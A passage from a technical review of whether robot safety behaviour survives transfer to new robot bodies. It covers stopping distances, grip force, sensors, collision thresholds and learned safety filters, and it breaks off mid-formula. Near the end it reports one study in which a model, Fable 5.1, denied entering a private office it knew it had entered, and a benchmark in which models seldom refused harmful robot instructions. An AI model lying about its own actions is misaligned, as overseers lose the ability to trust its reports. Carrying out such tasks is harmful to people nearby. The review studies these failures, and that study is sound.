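How far a robot arm travels before stopping can depend heavily on which joint is moving. ManualsLib's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance* reproduces figures for Elite's EC66 arm, fully extended and at full speed with a 6-kilogram payload. The base stops in 0.21 seconds after turning 0.21 radians, while the shoulder, moving downwards, takes 0.50 seconds and turns 0.60 radians. A point 0.9 meters from the joint would travel 19 centimeters before the base stops and 54 centimeters before the shoulder does. The gripper's speed would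 be the same in both cases, so a policy that bases its caution on gripper speed alone would treat them alike.

Some robots enforce a stopping limit themselves. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, engineers can set a maximum stopping time and distance, and the robot slows down whenever necessary to stay within them. Svarny and colleagues report that the second strictest preset on the UR10e allows 0.3 seconds and 0.3 meters, while the least strict allows 1 second and 2 meters. These limits hold only if someone has entered the correct payload.

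### Delay in the policy

Makers measure stopping from the moment the robot receives a stop command. If the learned policy is responsible for noticing the person, its own delay $T_p$ comes first, and the simple bound becomes

$$v \le \frac{d}{T_p + T_s}.$$

In the π0.5 setup described earlier, the time between images is 0.5 seconds at 50 actions per second and 1.25 seconds at 20. In the worst case, a hand appears just after the camera takes an image. The table shows the speeds that a 0.3-meter gap permits in that case, leaving out the time the network needs to compute its next actions.

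| Policy delay | Robot stops in 0.4 s | Robot stops in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.33 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 1.25 s | 0.18 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

When the delay is long, better brakes shorten the stopping distance only slightly. Moving a policy to a robot with a lower control rate can therefore reduce safety more than moving it to a heavier one. If a person is walking toward the robot, each extra half second of delay adds 0.8 meters to the required distance, on top of the distance the robot itself travels. A separate sensor that triggers the stop directly avoids $T_p$, though the sensor and controller have their own reaction time.

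### Halting a robot that has to balance

Stopping is a safe response for an arm bolted to a table, because its brakes can hold it in place. A humanoid stays upright only by continually adjusting its feet and joints. A common textbook model treats it as a single mass at a constant height $h$ on a weightless leg. If $x$ is the horizontal position of the mass and $p$ the point where the foot presses on the floor, then

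$$\ddot x = \frac gh\,(x-p),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Once the mass is ahead of the foot, it accelerates further forward, which is how a fall begins. To come to rest, the robot has to press on the floor at

$$p = x + \dot x\sqrt{h/g}.$$

A legged robot whose center of mass is 0.9 meters high and moves at 1 meter per second needs support 30 centimeters ahead of that center to stop. If its foot reaches only 15 centimeters ahead, the robot can stop without another step only from speeds below about 0.5 meters per second. At walking speed, freezing the joints would make it topple forwards, possibly onto the person it stopped for. Cutting the power could make its legs fold.

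Such a fall could do far more harm than the contact the stop was meant to prevent. A 60-kilogram robot whose center of mass drops 0.9 meters releases about 530 joules. In the contact model, a hand at the 280-newton limit absorbs about 0.5 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person, but even 1% would be about ten times what the hand absorbs at that limit.

The stop categories for industrial robots have different consequences for a humanoid. Svarny and colleagues explain that a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, category 1 cuts it once the robot has come to rest, and category 2 keeps it on. A robot that needs power to stand should take a step, regain its balance and, if possible, lower itself into a stable posture before losing power. This takes time and floor space, and the separation distance should allow for both.

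A policy that learned on a fixed arm to hold still when someone comes near has not learned to balance. On a humanoid, it could safely stop the arms only if a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

A robot that balances on two wheels has a similar problem. It has to lean back to slow down, and to lean back it first has to drive its wheels forward under its body. When it is commanded to stop because someone is standing in front of it, its base initially speeds up towards that person.

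## Grip force, touch sensing and cameras

Robots mostly touch things on purpose, to hold and move them. A person demonstrating how to lift a paper cup closes the gripper just enough to hold the cup without denting it, and the policy learns to repeat those closing commands. The same commands can produce a different force on another robot, because the force depends on the new gripper's opening, motor, fingertips and settings.

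### From a close command to a grip force

Many policies control the gripper with a single number, such as 0 for open and 1 for closed, and software converts it to the gripper's own units. Robotiq's *Control* (2019) describes a position register that runs from 0 to 255, so an output of 0.5 becomes about 128. If the opening shrinks evenly with the command, this leaves 42.5 millimeters between the fingers of Robotiq's 2F-85 gripper and 70 millimeters between those of the larger 2F-140. The same command would then make the 2F-85 squeeze a cup 60 millimeters wide, while the 2F-140 wouldn't touch it.

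Once the fingers meet the cup, they cannot reach their target position. The motor keeps pushing, and its current rises until it reaches the limit that the gripper's force setting allows. *Hoi!* (2025), which introduces a dataset of manipulation with force measurements, models this last step for its own gripper. In simplified form,

$$F = \eta(I)\,J(q)\,\tau(I),$$

where $I$ is the motor current and $\tau$ the torque it produces. The factor $J(q)$ comes from the geometry of the finger linkage at motor angle $q$, and $\eta$ corrects for friction and load. The same current can therefore produce different forces at different openings, and another gripper has different values for every term.

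The makers' force ranges also differ. Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019) covers the first two grippers in the table, and a supplier's listing, GlobalSpec's *Franka Emika GmbH Grippers Hand*, covers the third. The fourth is a research gripper from *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026). The last column assumes that force rises evenly with the setting.

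| Gripper | Force range | Force at 10% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Robotiq 2F-85 | 20 to 235 N | 41.5 N |
| Robotiq 2F-140 | 10 to 125 N | 21.5 N |
| Franka Hand | Up to 70 N continuous, 140 N maximum | 7 N (of the continuous force) |
| TF-Gripper | 0.45 to 45 N | 4.9 N |

A policy that learned to hold a berry with 2 newtons on the TF-Gripper cannot do so on the 2F-85, which has a minimum force of 20 newtons. The maximum force depends on the object's material. In its manual for the two grippers, Robotiq (2020) lists 155 newtons for one material and 115 for a softer rubber.

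If the policy outputs only a finger position, the engineer's force setting determines how hard the gripper squeezes. In FARM, the method in *Tactile-Conditioned Diffusion Policy for Force-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the policy outputs a grip force as well as a width. A force in newtons means the same thing on every gripper, but the new gripper must be able to produce and measure it.

### Friction and the smallest safe grip

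A grip can also be too weak. When two fingers hold an object from the sides, each can support at most $\mu F$ of its weight through friction, where $F$ is the force per finger and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. To lift a mass $m$ with upward acceleration $a$, each finger needs a force of at least

$$F = \frac{m(g+a)}{2\mu}.$$

Holding a 0.5-kilogram object still takes 4.9 newtons per finger with rubber pads, for which $\mu = 0.5$ is plausible, and 12.3 newtons with smooth fingers at $\mu = 0.2$. A demonstrator with rubber pads might use 6 newtons, which is gentle and leaves some margin, but the object would slip from smooth fingers at the same force.

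The arm's motion also changes the minimum grip force. If the arm is moving down at 0.5 meters per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, the acceleration is 5 m/s² and the rubber-padded fingers need 7.4 newtons. A 6-newton grip that works in normal use would slip during this stop, so a robot that brakes harder to protect people may drop what it is carrying.

Payload ratings depend on the same assumptions. Robotiq (2020) rates its Hand-E gripper to hold 4.7 kilograms by friction, but only with silicone-covered fingertips, a steel object and low acceleration.

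Some controllers tighten the grip when they detect slipping. *FORTH* (2026) tested one called SlipGuard in 1,200 episodes with five object shapes, masses up to one kilogram and sudden changes in friction. SlipGuard never dropped an object and needed no retuning, but its median peak force was 2.34 times the minimum needed to hold the object. For the half-kilogram object in smooth fingers, that would be about 29 newtons. The threshold for detecting a slip also shifts with each sensor's offset. On recordings from real sensors, the detector's false-alarm rate before any slip was 2.4% or 3.1%, depending on the statistic.

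### Transfer between grippers and hands

A different type of gripper may need a different way of grasping. A suction cup can lift a DVD case off a table, while a two-finger gripper may have to slide it to the edge and grasp it from the side. For *Gripper-aware Vision Language Action Models*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 103,000 demonstrations with five types of gripper, including suction cups, soft fingers and a five-fingered hand. They gave π0.5 learned codes for the robot, the gripper type and the individual gripper. In simulation, its average success rate was 66.0% with these codes, compared with 58.4% without them.

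With unfamiliar grippers, the model sometimes chose a suitable strategy but failed to line up the fingers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to missing geometric detail and note that their codes don't explicitly model contact. The codes can help the policy choose between sliding and lifting, but they don't specify how hard the fingers will press.

Robot hands are harder still because they differ in the number of fingers and joints. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces XL-VLA, which gives four different hands a shared action code. Each hand has its own encoder and decoder, trained on random joint positions. The training objective penalizes differences between hands in the distance and direction from the thumb to each finger, so one code should produce a similar pinch on all four hands.

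The researchers then trained a single policy on 2,000 demonstrations of ten tasks. Averaged over all hands and tasks, it succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 32% for π0 trained on the same data. (Their text gives 90% and 55%, but those figures match only one task in their table.) XL-VLA also outperformed a standard method of matching fingertip positions in tests on combinations of hand and task missing from its training data.

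The shared code describes the shape of the hand but not its force, which depends on the motors. As with an arm's joints, stiffer control of the fingers produces more force from the same target. In one test, Jiang and colleagues replayed motions from one hand on another and counted a replay as successful if the hand neither lost contact nor collided with itself, so a hand that dented the cup would have passed.

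### Force signals that are missing, rescaled or late

A policy can adjust its grip if it receives a force reading. In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) measured how much the reading matters by training two policies on recordings from a glove with force sensors. The policies were identical except that one received the fingertip forces and the other received zeros. Both then controlled a robot hand that had no touch sensors and estimated force from its motor currents.

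Each policy picked up and held a plastic cup in all 25 trials, but the median grip was 1.20 newtons with the force input and 2.55 newtons without it. These forces are approximate, and the estimate saturates near 5 newtons, so the experiment does not show how hard either policy squeezed at first contact.

Sarusi's second policy had learned to work without force readings. A policy that has learned to rely on them would probably do worse if they were removed. If the software replaces the missing readings with zeros, the policy receives the same input as when the fingers are touching nothing, and it may keep closing them.

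The effect is larger in clutter, where the robot also presses against things it cannot see well. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) compared policies that pulled an object out from among others, in 40 trials each. The policy without force or touch sensing failed to react to a large contact force 412 times, compared with 22 times for one with force information.

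A change in a signal's scale is harder to notice than a missing signal. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) calibrates each joint of a robot hand so that its motor current becomes a force signal between 0 and 1, matching the signal in simulation. If a reading of 1 means 10 newtons on the old hand and 40 on the new one, a policy that stops closing the hand at 0.2 would stop at 2 newtons on the old hand and 8 on the new one.

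Changing the gripper can also shift a wrist force sensor's readings, because the sensor carries the gripper's weight. The 2F-85 weighs 925 grams and the Franka Hand about 700, a difference of 2.2 newtons. If a policy learned to stop pressing on a table at 3 newtons with the lighter gripper, it would have to press with 5.2 newtons with the heavier one to get the same reading, unless someone reset the sensor's zero.

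Replacing a force sensor with an estimate from motor current usually adds noise. In tests on 442 frames, *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) found that the current-based estimate was off by 4.20 newtons on average, compared with 0.91 newtons for an estimate from camera images of the bending gripper. An error of 4 newtons matters little when the robot grips a hammer, but it is larger than both median grip forces on the plastic cup.

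Delay matters most when something unexpected happens during a grasp. In *What is the Better Curriculum* (2026), a person pushed a cup sideways with a stick while the robot was placing it. Using a π0.5 policy without touch sensing, the robot kept hold of the cup in 11 of 20 trials. When the same policy controlled the arm and a fast reflex controlled the gripper, the robot kept hold in all 20. Some grippers add their own delay. *ForceBand* (2026) reports that a Robotiq gripper responded too slowly for accurate force tracking, so the researchers had it settle at a fixed force before the policy continued.

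### Moving a policy between touch sensors

Touch sensors measure contact in different ways. Some film a soft pad from inside as it deforms, and others measure changes in a magnetic field or in electrical resistance. A policy trained on images of a deforming pad cannot directly use 15 magnetic readings.

In *TactX*, Park, Bhadang and colleagues (2026) mounted a different sensor on each finger of a gripper and recorded from both as the fingers grasped the same object. They used these paired readings to train a network for each sensor that turns its readings into a shared code of 16 numbers. They trained policies with one sensor and ran them with another, without retraining, on tasks such as inserting a plug and wiping a board.

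| Input to the policy | Same sensor as in training | Different sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 63% | 27.5% |
| Cameras and shared touch code | 81% | 45.9% |

The shared code helps, but success still falls by about 35 points. It falls by a similar amount for the camera-only policies, even though they don't use the touch readings. The sensors differ in shape and surface, so the fingers probably look and grip differently, which would account for part of the loss in both rows.

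Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. Averaged over the tasks, policies with the shared code succeeded in 49% of trials when they moved from the resistive sensor to the magnetic one, and in 23% the other way. Park and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on the simpler magnetic signal may not learn to use the finer detail of the resistive sensor. They also reduced each sensor's output to a yes-or-no contact signal. Policies using that signal succeeded in about 25% of trials on average, slightly less than with cameras alone. Each sensor needed its own threshold for "contact", so even a simple rule like "stop when you touch something" needs recalibration for each sensor.

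*UniForce* (2026) bases its shared code on force and reports a smaller loss in performance. A wiping policy trained with one sensor succeeded in 50% of trials with that sensor, and in 45% and 60% with two others. The same kind of policy without touch input succeeded in 20%, and its contact with the surface was less steady. *FTP-1* (2026) covers more hardware, with five setups that include two sensors missing from its pretraining data, but it fine-tunes the policy for each setup.

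*TactX* and *UniForce* both changed only the sensor and kept the robot largely the same. The 2026 survey *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* concludes that convincing zero-shot transfer is still largely absent between robots that also differ in body, joints and action format.

### Moved, missing and frozen cameras

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a policy can learn to line up a grasp by where the object appears in the image. If someone mounts the camera in a slightly different place, the same image corresponds to a different gripper position. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) moved the wrist camera by 2, 4 and 6 centimeters in simulation, and also tilted it by up to 9 degrees in half the cases. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 95.2% to 90.5%, 20.9% and 6.1%, respectively.

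They repeated the test on a real xArm6 with ten tasks and nine altered camera mounts. Success fell from 78% to 36.7%. Adding a network that converts the image features back towards the original view raised it to 48.7%. Without this network, the robot tended to bring the object in front of the camera instead of between its fingers. Each finger of its 2F-85 gripper is at most 4.25 centimeters from the center, so an error of 4 centimeters can bring a finger down on the object or on a hand holding it.

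Even with the added network, the gripper sometimes opened too early under large shifts, although the robot had located the object correctly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy's view of the gripper was not clear enough to show whether it was holding anything. Opening early might only mean a failed task if the robot is holding a toy block, but it could scald someone if the robot is carrying hot coffee.

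Room cameras can cause similar failures. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that the success rate of a conventional VLA trained on a single viewpoint fell to 6.3% when the camera shifted by 15 degrees.

How much a missing camera matters depends on whether the policy trained with it. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) blacked out one camera at a time for a policy trained with a room camera and a wrist camera. Success fell from 80.5% to 66.6% without the room camera and to 0.2% without the wrist camera. Policies retrained without a wrist camera lost much less. Their success fell from 47.1% to 27.5% in *TAVIS* (2026), and only from 96% to 94% on one task in *StereoPolicy* (2026). The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that an engineer who removes a camera should retrain the policy rather than feed it black images.

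*StereoPolicy* notes that transparent objects often produce missing or noisy depth readings. A policy that learned to slow down as the measured distance shrinks may therefore approach a drinking glass at full speed if the new robot's depth camera doesn't detect it.

An outdated image can be more dangerous than no image. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced camera images with black frames or kept repeating an old image. The table gives results for π0.5 on a simulated Franka Panda when the wrist camera failed at the start of the task.

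| Measure | Normal | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Runs that moved another object by over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Runs with force above 100 N for at least five steps | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Runs that exceeded a joint speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A frozen image looks normal, so at first the policy outputs nearly the same commands as usual. Its commands then drift from the usual ones, probably because the image never shows the gripper arriving. Both faults made the robot fail at the task, but only the frozen image made it press hard on its surroundings, which a success rate doesn't measure.

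Joint readings can partly replace a missing image. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs if it had joint readings and in 28.7% if it had trained without them. On a real WidowX arm, the policy completed 9 of 10 trials with the room camera blacked out, but in 2 of those 9 the robot touched something other than its target.

### Collision detection and undeclared payloads

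Many arms also detect contact anywhere along their links. The controller uses a model of the robot to predict the torque that each joint needs for its current motion and subtracts this from the measured torque:

$$r = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{model}}(q,\dot q,\ddot q).$$

If nothing is touching the arm and the model is accurate, the difference $r$ is close to zero. If it exceeds a threshold, the robot stops. Some arms estimate the torque from motor currents, while others measure it with dedicated sensors. According to TUM's *fact sheet franka emika*, the Franka arm has torque sensors in all seven joints, but its gripper senses force only through current. The arm's data sheet from Franka Emika (2019) gives a collision reaction time below 50 milliseconds in normal conditions and below 100 at worst. At 0.3 meters per second, an arm travels 3 centimeters in 100 milliseconds.

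The model has to include the payload. If an arm is stretched out level and carries an undeclared 2 kilograms at a distance of 0.8 meters from a joint, the load adds 15.7 newton-meters to the measured torque:

$$2 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 = 15.7.$$

This is about a hundred times the 0.15 newton-meter torque accuracy in the Franka data sheet. With a threshold of 10 newton-meters, the robot stops even though nothing has touched it.

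An engineer who doesn't know the cause may raise the threshold to 30 newton-meters. The false stops end, but the robot no longer detects light contacts. With the correct payload and the original threshold, the arm would stop when something pushed on it with 12.5 newtons at 0.8 meters from the joint. With the undeclared payload and the higher threshold, the arm can press down on a hand at the same point with 57 newtons before it stops, because the hand's upward push first cancels the torque from the extra weight. If the hand is under the forearm, 0.3 meters from the joint, the force can reach 152 newtons, above the 140-newton limit for sustained contact.

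Entering the correct payload avoids both problems, but the payload changes whenever the robot picks something up. A policy that handles different objects therefore needs either a controller that updates the payload after each grasp or a threshold that allows for the heaviest object.

The same error affects policies that receive joint torques. A policy that learned to stop when the torque rises may not move with a heavier gripper, because the extra weight keeps the torque readings high. Fine-tuning on normal work with that gripper would teach the policy to keep moving at those readings, but it might then fail to stop for a contact that produces a similar torque.

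### Thresholds based on link mass and speed

A fixed threshold treats a slow touch from a light part of the arm like a fast blow from a heavy one. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) estimates the force of each contact from the speed and effective mass of the link that was hit, using the contact formula from ISO 10218-2. The robot stops only if the estimate exceeds the limit for the back of a hand.

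The test used a UR10e with a pressure-sensitive skin that detects which part of the arm has touched something. The arm moved between three hanging buckets, which stood in for human arms, and a force gauge on a tabletop, which stood in for a trapped hand. The table gives averages over ten runs for each rule at 600 millimeters per second, but the arm approached the gauge at no more than 400 millimeters per second so that the robot's own safety controller would not interrupt the run.

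| Stopping rule | Task time | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at every contact | 14.5 s | 8 |
| Estimate force from half the mass of the links up to the contact | 10 s | 6 |
| Estimate force from effective mass | 8 s | 4 |

The evidence for productivity is stronger than the evidence for safety. In 60 impacts on the gauge at 400 millimeters per second, the average force was 98 newtons, well below the 175 newtons that the effective-mass method predicted. However, the gauge had foam on top, because without it the robot's safety system interrupted the tests. Rustler and colleagues estimate that the average would have been 117 newtons without foam, with a standard deviation of 53, so some impacts probably would have exceeded 140 newtons. In the earlier measurements by Kirschner and colleagues, several arms hit a force gauge harder than the formula predicted. Rustler and colleagues describe their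 results as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a complete safety validation.

The method needs a dynamic model of each robot, and its effect varies between robots. At lower speeds, a simulated KUKA iiwa stopped more often with the effective mass than with the simpler mass estimate. On the UR10e, the two rules performed about equally at those speeds.

In ordinary collision detection, an undeclared payload makes the robot stop when nothing has touched it. In the adaptive method, it can also make the estimated mass too low, so the robot keeps moving after a blow that should have stopped it.

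## Tests of learned safety on robots outside the training set

A new body can change what a learned command does. Whether safe behavior can be learned on some robots and then used on others is a separate question, and *CrossSafe* comes closest to testing it directly. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a safety filter on several robots and ran it on another that was not used in training. The filter checks the actions of an ordinary motion planner, so the experiment tests whether learned obstacle avoidance transfers, not whether a VLA's own safe behavior does.

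### How the filter judges an action

The method comes from control theory, where it is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from $h(s)$, the smallest gap in state $s$ between the obstacle and the robot or anything the robot is holding. The gap is negative if they overlap. The safety value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t\ge 0} h(s_t),$$

which is the narrowest gap that will occur from now on if the robot avoids the obstacle as well as it possibly can. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will hit the obstacle whatever it does. An arm can be five centimeters from a box and already have a negative value because it is moving too fast to stop.

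A network called the critic learns a version of this value for individual actions, $Q(s,a)$. The filter then applies a simple rule 25 times a second:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{planner}} & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{planner}}) \ge 0 \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a second network, trained to choose the action with the highest score. After each replacement, the planner makes a new plan from wherever the arm has ended up.

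To help the training converge, the critic learns from a target that gives less weight to the future:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This can delay an intervention. Suppose the gap shrinks by one centimeter per step and the gripper will end up overlapping the box by one centimeter whatever it does. With three centimeters left, the formula gives about −0.1 and the filter intervenes. With four centimeters left, it gives +0.3 and the filter lets the action through. Even a perfectly trained critic could therefore let an arm enter a state from which it can no longer avoid the box. The experiments don't show how many collisions happened this way.

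The networks have to work on arms with different numbers of joints, so their input describes the robot as a list with one entry for each moving link and each gripper. Each entry contains the position, orientation and speed of the link or gripper, its place in the chain and the arm it belongs to. Positions are divided by the arm's reach, which gives similar values for similar poses of a short and a long arm. The entries leave out joint angles because zero positions and directions of rotation differ between robots.

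The software uses the Jacobian to calculate how each link would move under a proposed action, and the critic compares that movement with the surroundings. Each link gets a score, and the lowest scores count most toward the total, so an elbow heading for the box can trigger an intervention even when the gripper is well clear. The replacement action is a set of joint movements, which lets the filter choose different whole-arm motions on different robots. The description includes shape and speed but not mass, payload or braking distance.

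### Collisions on familiar and unfamiliar robots

The tests ran in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. Of the five robots, the Franka Panda has seven joints per arm, and the Piper, ARX-X5, UR5 and Aloha have six. The five tasks included stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. A drink box about the size of a small toaster stood between the object and its destination. The planner computed its paths without accounting for the box, so any avoidance had to come from the filter.

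Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, each on four of five robots, and tested every filter on all five robots. They ran each combination of task and robot 50 times. A run counted as a collision if the robot, or an object in its gripper, touched the box at all.

Without a filter, 64.1% of runs had a collision. With a filter, the collision rate was 39.8% on the robots in the training set and 49.8% on the held-out robot. The last column of the table shows results for filters trained on only one robot, a comparison described below.

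| Robot | No filter | Robot in training set | Robot held out, filter trained on four others | Robot held out, filter trained on one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 45.8% |
| Franka Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 59.5% |
| UR5 | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% | 63.9% |
| Aloha | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 34.8% |

On the held-out Piper, collisions rose from 129 to 140 in 250 runs (51.6% to 56%) when the filter was used. The increase could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the filter did harm. It is much stronger evidence that the filter failed to help, because filters trained on the Piper reduced the rate to 29.3%.

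The ARX-X5 and the UR5 had fewer collisions when they were held out of training than when they were included. There is no obvious reason an unfamiliar robot should be easier to protect, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs. The researchers trained only one filter for each held-out robot. Across those five filters, the collision rate had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, more than half the average improvement of 14.3 points.

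The filter replaced 13.2% of actions on robots in the training set and 9.2% on held-out robots, but the held-out robots had more collisions. This suggests that the critic often failed to detect danger on new robots. If the problem had been a poor choice of escape motion, the filter would more likely have intervened often without preventing collisions.

A low collision rate can also mean that the robot no longer does its job. On the Aloha, filters trained on that robot cut collisions from 66.4% to 13.3%, but task success fell from 24.0% to 2.2%. Across all five robots, task success was 32.2% without a filter, 23.7% with a filter on robots it had trained on, and 29.4% with a filter on robots held out of training.

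Two features of the setup probably make the results better than they would be on a new physical robot. First, the filter uses image and robot encoders from HoloBrain-0, an existing robot model that may have been trained on the held-out robots, so those robots may have been new only to the filter itself. Second, the calculation for each action took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, but the robot needs an action every 40 milliseconds. A simulation can be paused during the calculation, but a real arm would need faster hardware or a lower control rate. Tabbara and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work and state that the filter offers no formal guarantee.

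### Versions with less information about the arm

The Franka is the hardest test of transfer because its filter had trained only on six-jointed arms and had to control a seventh joint. The full filter lowered the arm's collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%, but three reduced versions did not lower it. Without the added link features such as speed, the rate was 66.4%, one more collision than with no filter. Without the distances and directions from each link to its surroundings, it was 79.2%, and without both sets of inputs it was 76.0%.

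On the Franka, a less complete description of the arm removed the benefit or made things worse. Averaged over all five held-out robots, the three reduced versions had collision rates between 49.7% and 53.4%, hardly different from the full filter's 49.8%. The evidence that the detailed description helps therefore comes largely from one robot, the Franka.

A fourth version, X-VLA-Safe, replaced HoloBrain-0's encoders with those of the VLA X-VLA. It received the state of each gripper but no information about the links behind the gripper. It produced replacement actions as gripper movements, which inverse kinematics converted into joint movements. On held-out robots, collisions fell to 53.8%, but the mean contact force rose from 179.6 to 247.0 newtons.

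That mean counts runs without a collision as zero, so dividing it by the collision rate gives the average force in runs with a collision. This was about 280 newtons without a filter, 459 with X-VLA-Safe and 207 with the full filter, so X-VLA-Safe made collisions less frequent but more forceful. The force varied so much between its five filters (a standard deviation of 144.6 newtons) that one or two robots may account for most of the increase. X-VLA-Safe also differs from the full filter in several ways, so the test doesn't prove that the missing links caused the difference. However, the collisions in the EmbodiSteer experiments also came from policies with no information about the arm behind the gripper.

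### Training on more robots

*CrossSafe* gives some evidence that training a filter on more robots makes it safer on robots it hasn't trained on. Filters trained on one robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the other four, while filters trained on four robots had a rate of 49.8% on the fifth. The mean contact force was also lower with four training robots, at 102.9 newtons instead of 144.8.

The gain was uneven, however. As the table shows, the filters trained on four robots did better on the Franka, the ARX-X5 and the UR5, but about ten points worse on the Piper and the Aloha. They also started with four times as many recorded runs, so part of the gain may come from having more data, not just more kinds of robot. Going from one robot to four lowered the collision rate by 4.6 points, or about 1.5 points per extra robot. At that pace it would take around 30 more robots to bring the rate down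 to 5%, and it could take more, because returns from extra data usually shrink.

Kim and colleagues raise a different objection, about what the data contain. Large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, and a policy can learn from these without learning to stop, ask for clarification or recover from a mistake. Kim and colleagues compare this with language models, where scale alone did not produce safe behavior and developers had to select and label data for it. For robots, the equivalent would be recordings of near misses, failed attempts and tasks completed unsafely, along with force measurements. Data from robots working in empty rooms would not teach a policy about people, even if it came from a thousand robots.

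Training on varied robots also cannot make up for information that the network never receives. The filter in *CrossSafe* receives the same input from two identical arms in the same pose and moving at the same speed, even if one has an empty gripper and the other is holding five kilograms. The loaded arm's stopping distance can be several times longer. A network with a record of recent commands and movements could infer the load from how slowly the arm responds, and training on many bodies would probably help it do so. Without such a record, the best it can learn is to treat every arm as heavily loaded, which is safe but slow.

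### Judgments about meaning

Avoiding a box depends mostly on geometry, whereas handling a glass safely also depends on recognizing that it is fragile. Kim and colleagues expect such judgments about meaning to transfer more readily than physical limits, which is plausible because a glass is fragile whichever arm picks it up. But the judgment protects the glass only if it guides the robot's actions, and two recent studies suggest that it often fails to do so even on the original robot.

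The study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, described earlier, found that Claude models were much less safe when controlling a simulated robot than in text. It doesn't compare two robots, so it can't show whether a model's safety judgments on one robot carry over to another. But a new robot usually has different cameras in different places, so a model can misunderstand its surroundings in new ways.

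In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. That rate, too, comes from a scenario designed to provoke failures, but an engineer checking whether a robot has stayed careful after a move should look at its motion logs rather than rely on its own account.

The RoboHarm benchmark tested models' judgment on real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open VLA MolmoAct2 were given instructions for five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials. The robot did not necessarily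 complete the harmful task in the trials without a refusal. But a model that does not reliably refuse on its first robot has no working refusal behavior to transfer to a second.

### Safety training for VLAs

Most VLAs learn caution only as a by-product of imitation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train for it explicitly with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Their policies carry out household tasks that combine driving around with handling objects. The policy $\pi$ earns a reward $r$ for progress on the task and incurs costs $c_i$ for unsafe events, and training looks for

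$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the budget for each kind of cost. Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% improvement in safety over the best earlier method, with task performance up by 3.85%.

The budget applies to the average over many runs. A policy with a cost of 1 in every run has the same average as one with a cost of 10 in every tenth run, though the second may be far more dangerous. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training makes safety a soft goal because nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running, and it adds a separate constraint layer to enforce one. Some conflicts between goals also remain under any budget. According to *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), the LIBERO-Safety benchmark revealed trade-offs between safe motion, task success and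 following the meaning of an instruction, even though it supplies 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the learned safety holds up under conditions that differ from training. Kim and colleagues describe these stress tests as perceptual and semantic perturbations, roughly changes in what the robot perceives and what the task is about. A policy could pass both kinds of test and still fail on a new robot, where the same output produces a different motion.

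*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) builds on this work, using the same kind of safety value as *CrossSafe*, but during training. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training improves only the task reward. Elsewhere, it only pushes the action towards a higher safety value. The finished policy runs without a filter, so its safe behavior is entirely learned. Over five test environments, the method lowered the cumulative safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

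The environments include a wheeled TurtleBot, a household robot and a Franka FR3 arm, each with its own VLA and its own safety training. The results therefore show that the training method works on several robots, but not whether caution learned on one would transfer to another.

One part of the method does bear on that question. A vision-language model rates each camera image on questions such as "How close is the nearest obstacle?", and a weighted sum of the answers gives a danger score $\rho$. On the TurtleBot the score can go up to 19. Tayal and Nambi found these scores to be specific to each platform, so they fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to recorded runs that carry a label for whether anything unsafe happened. The safety margin is then

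$$\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b),$$

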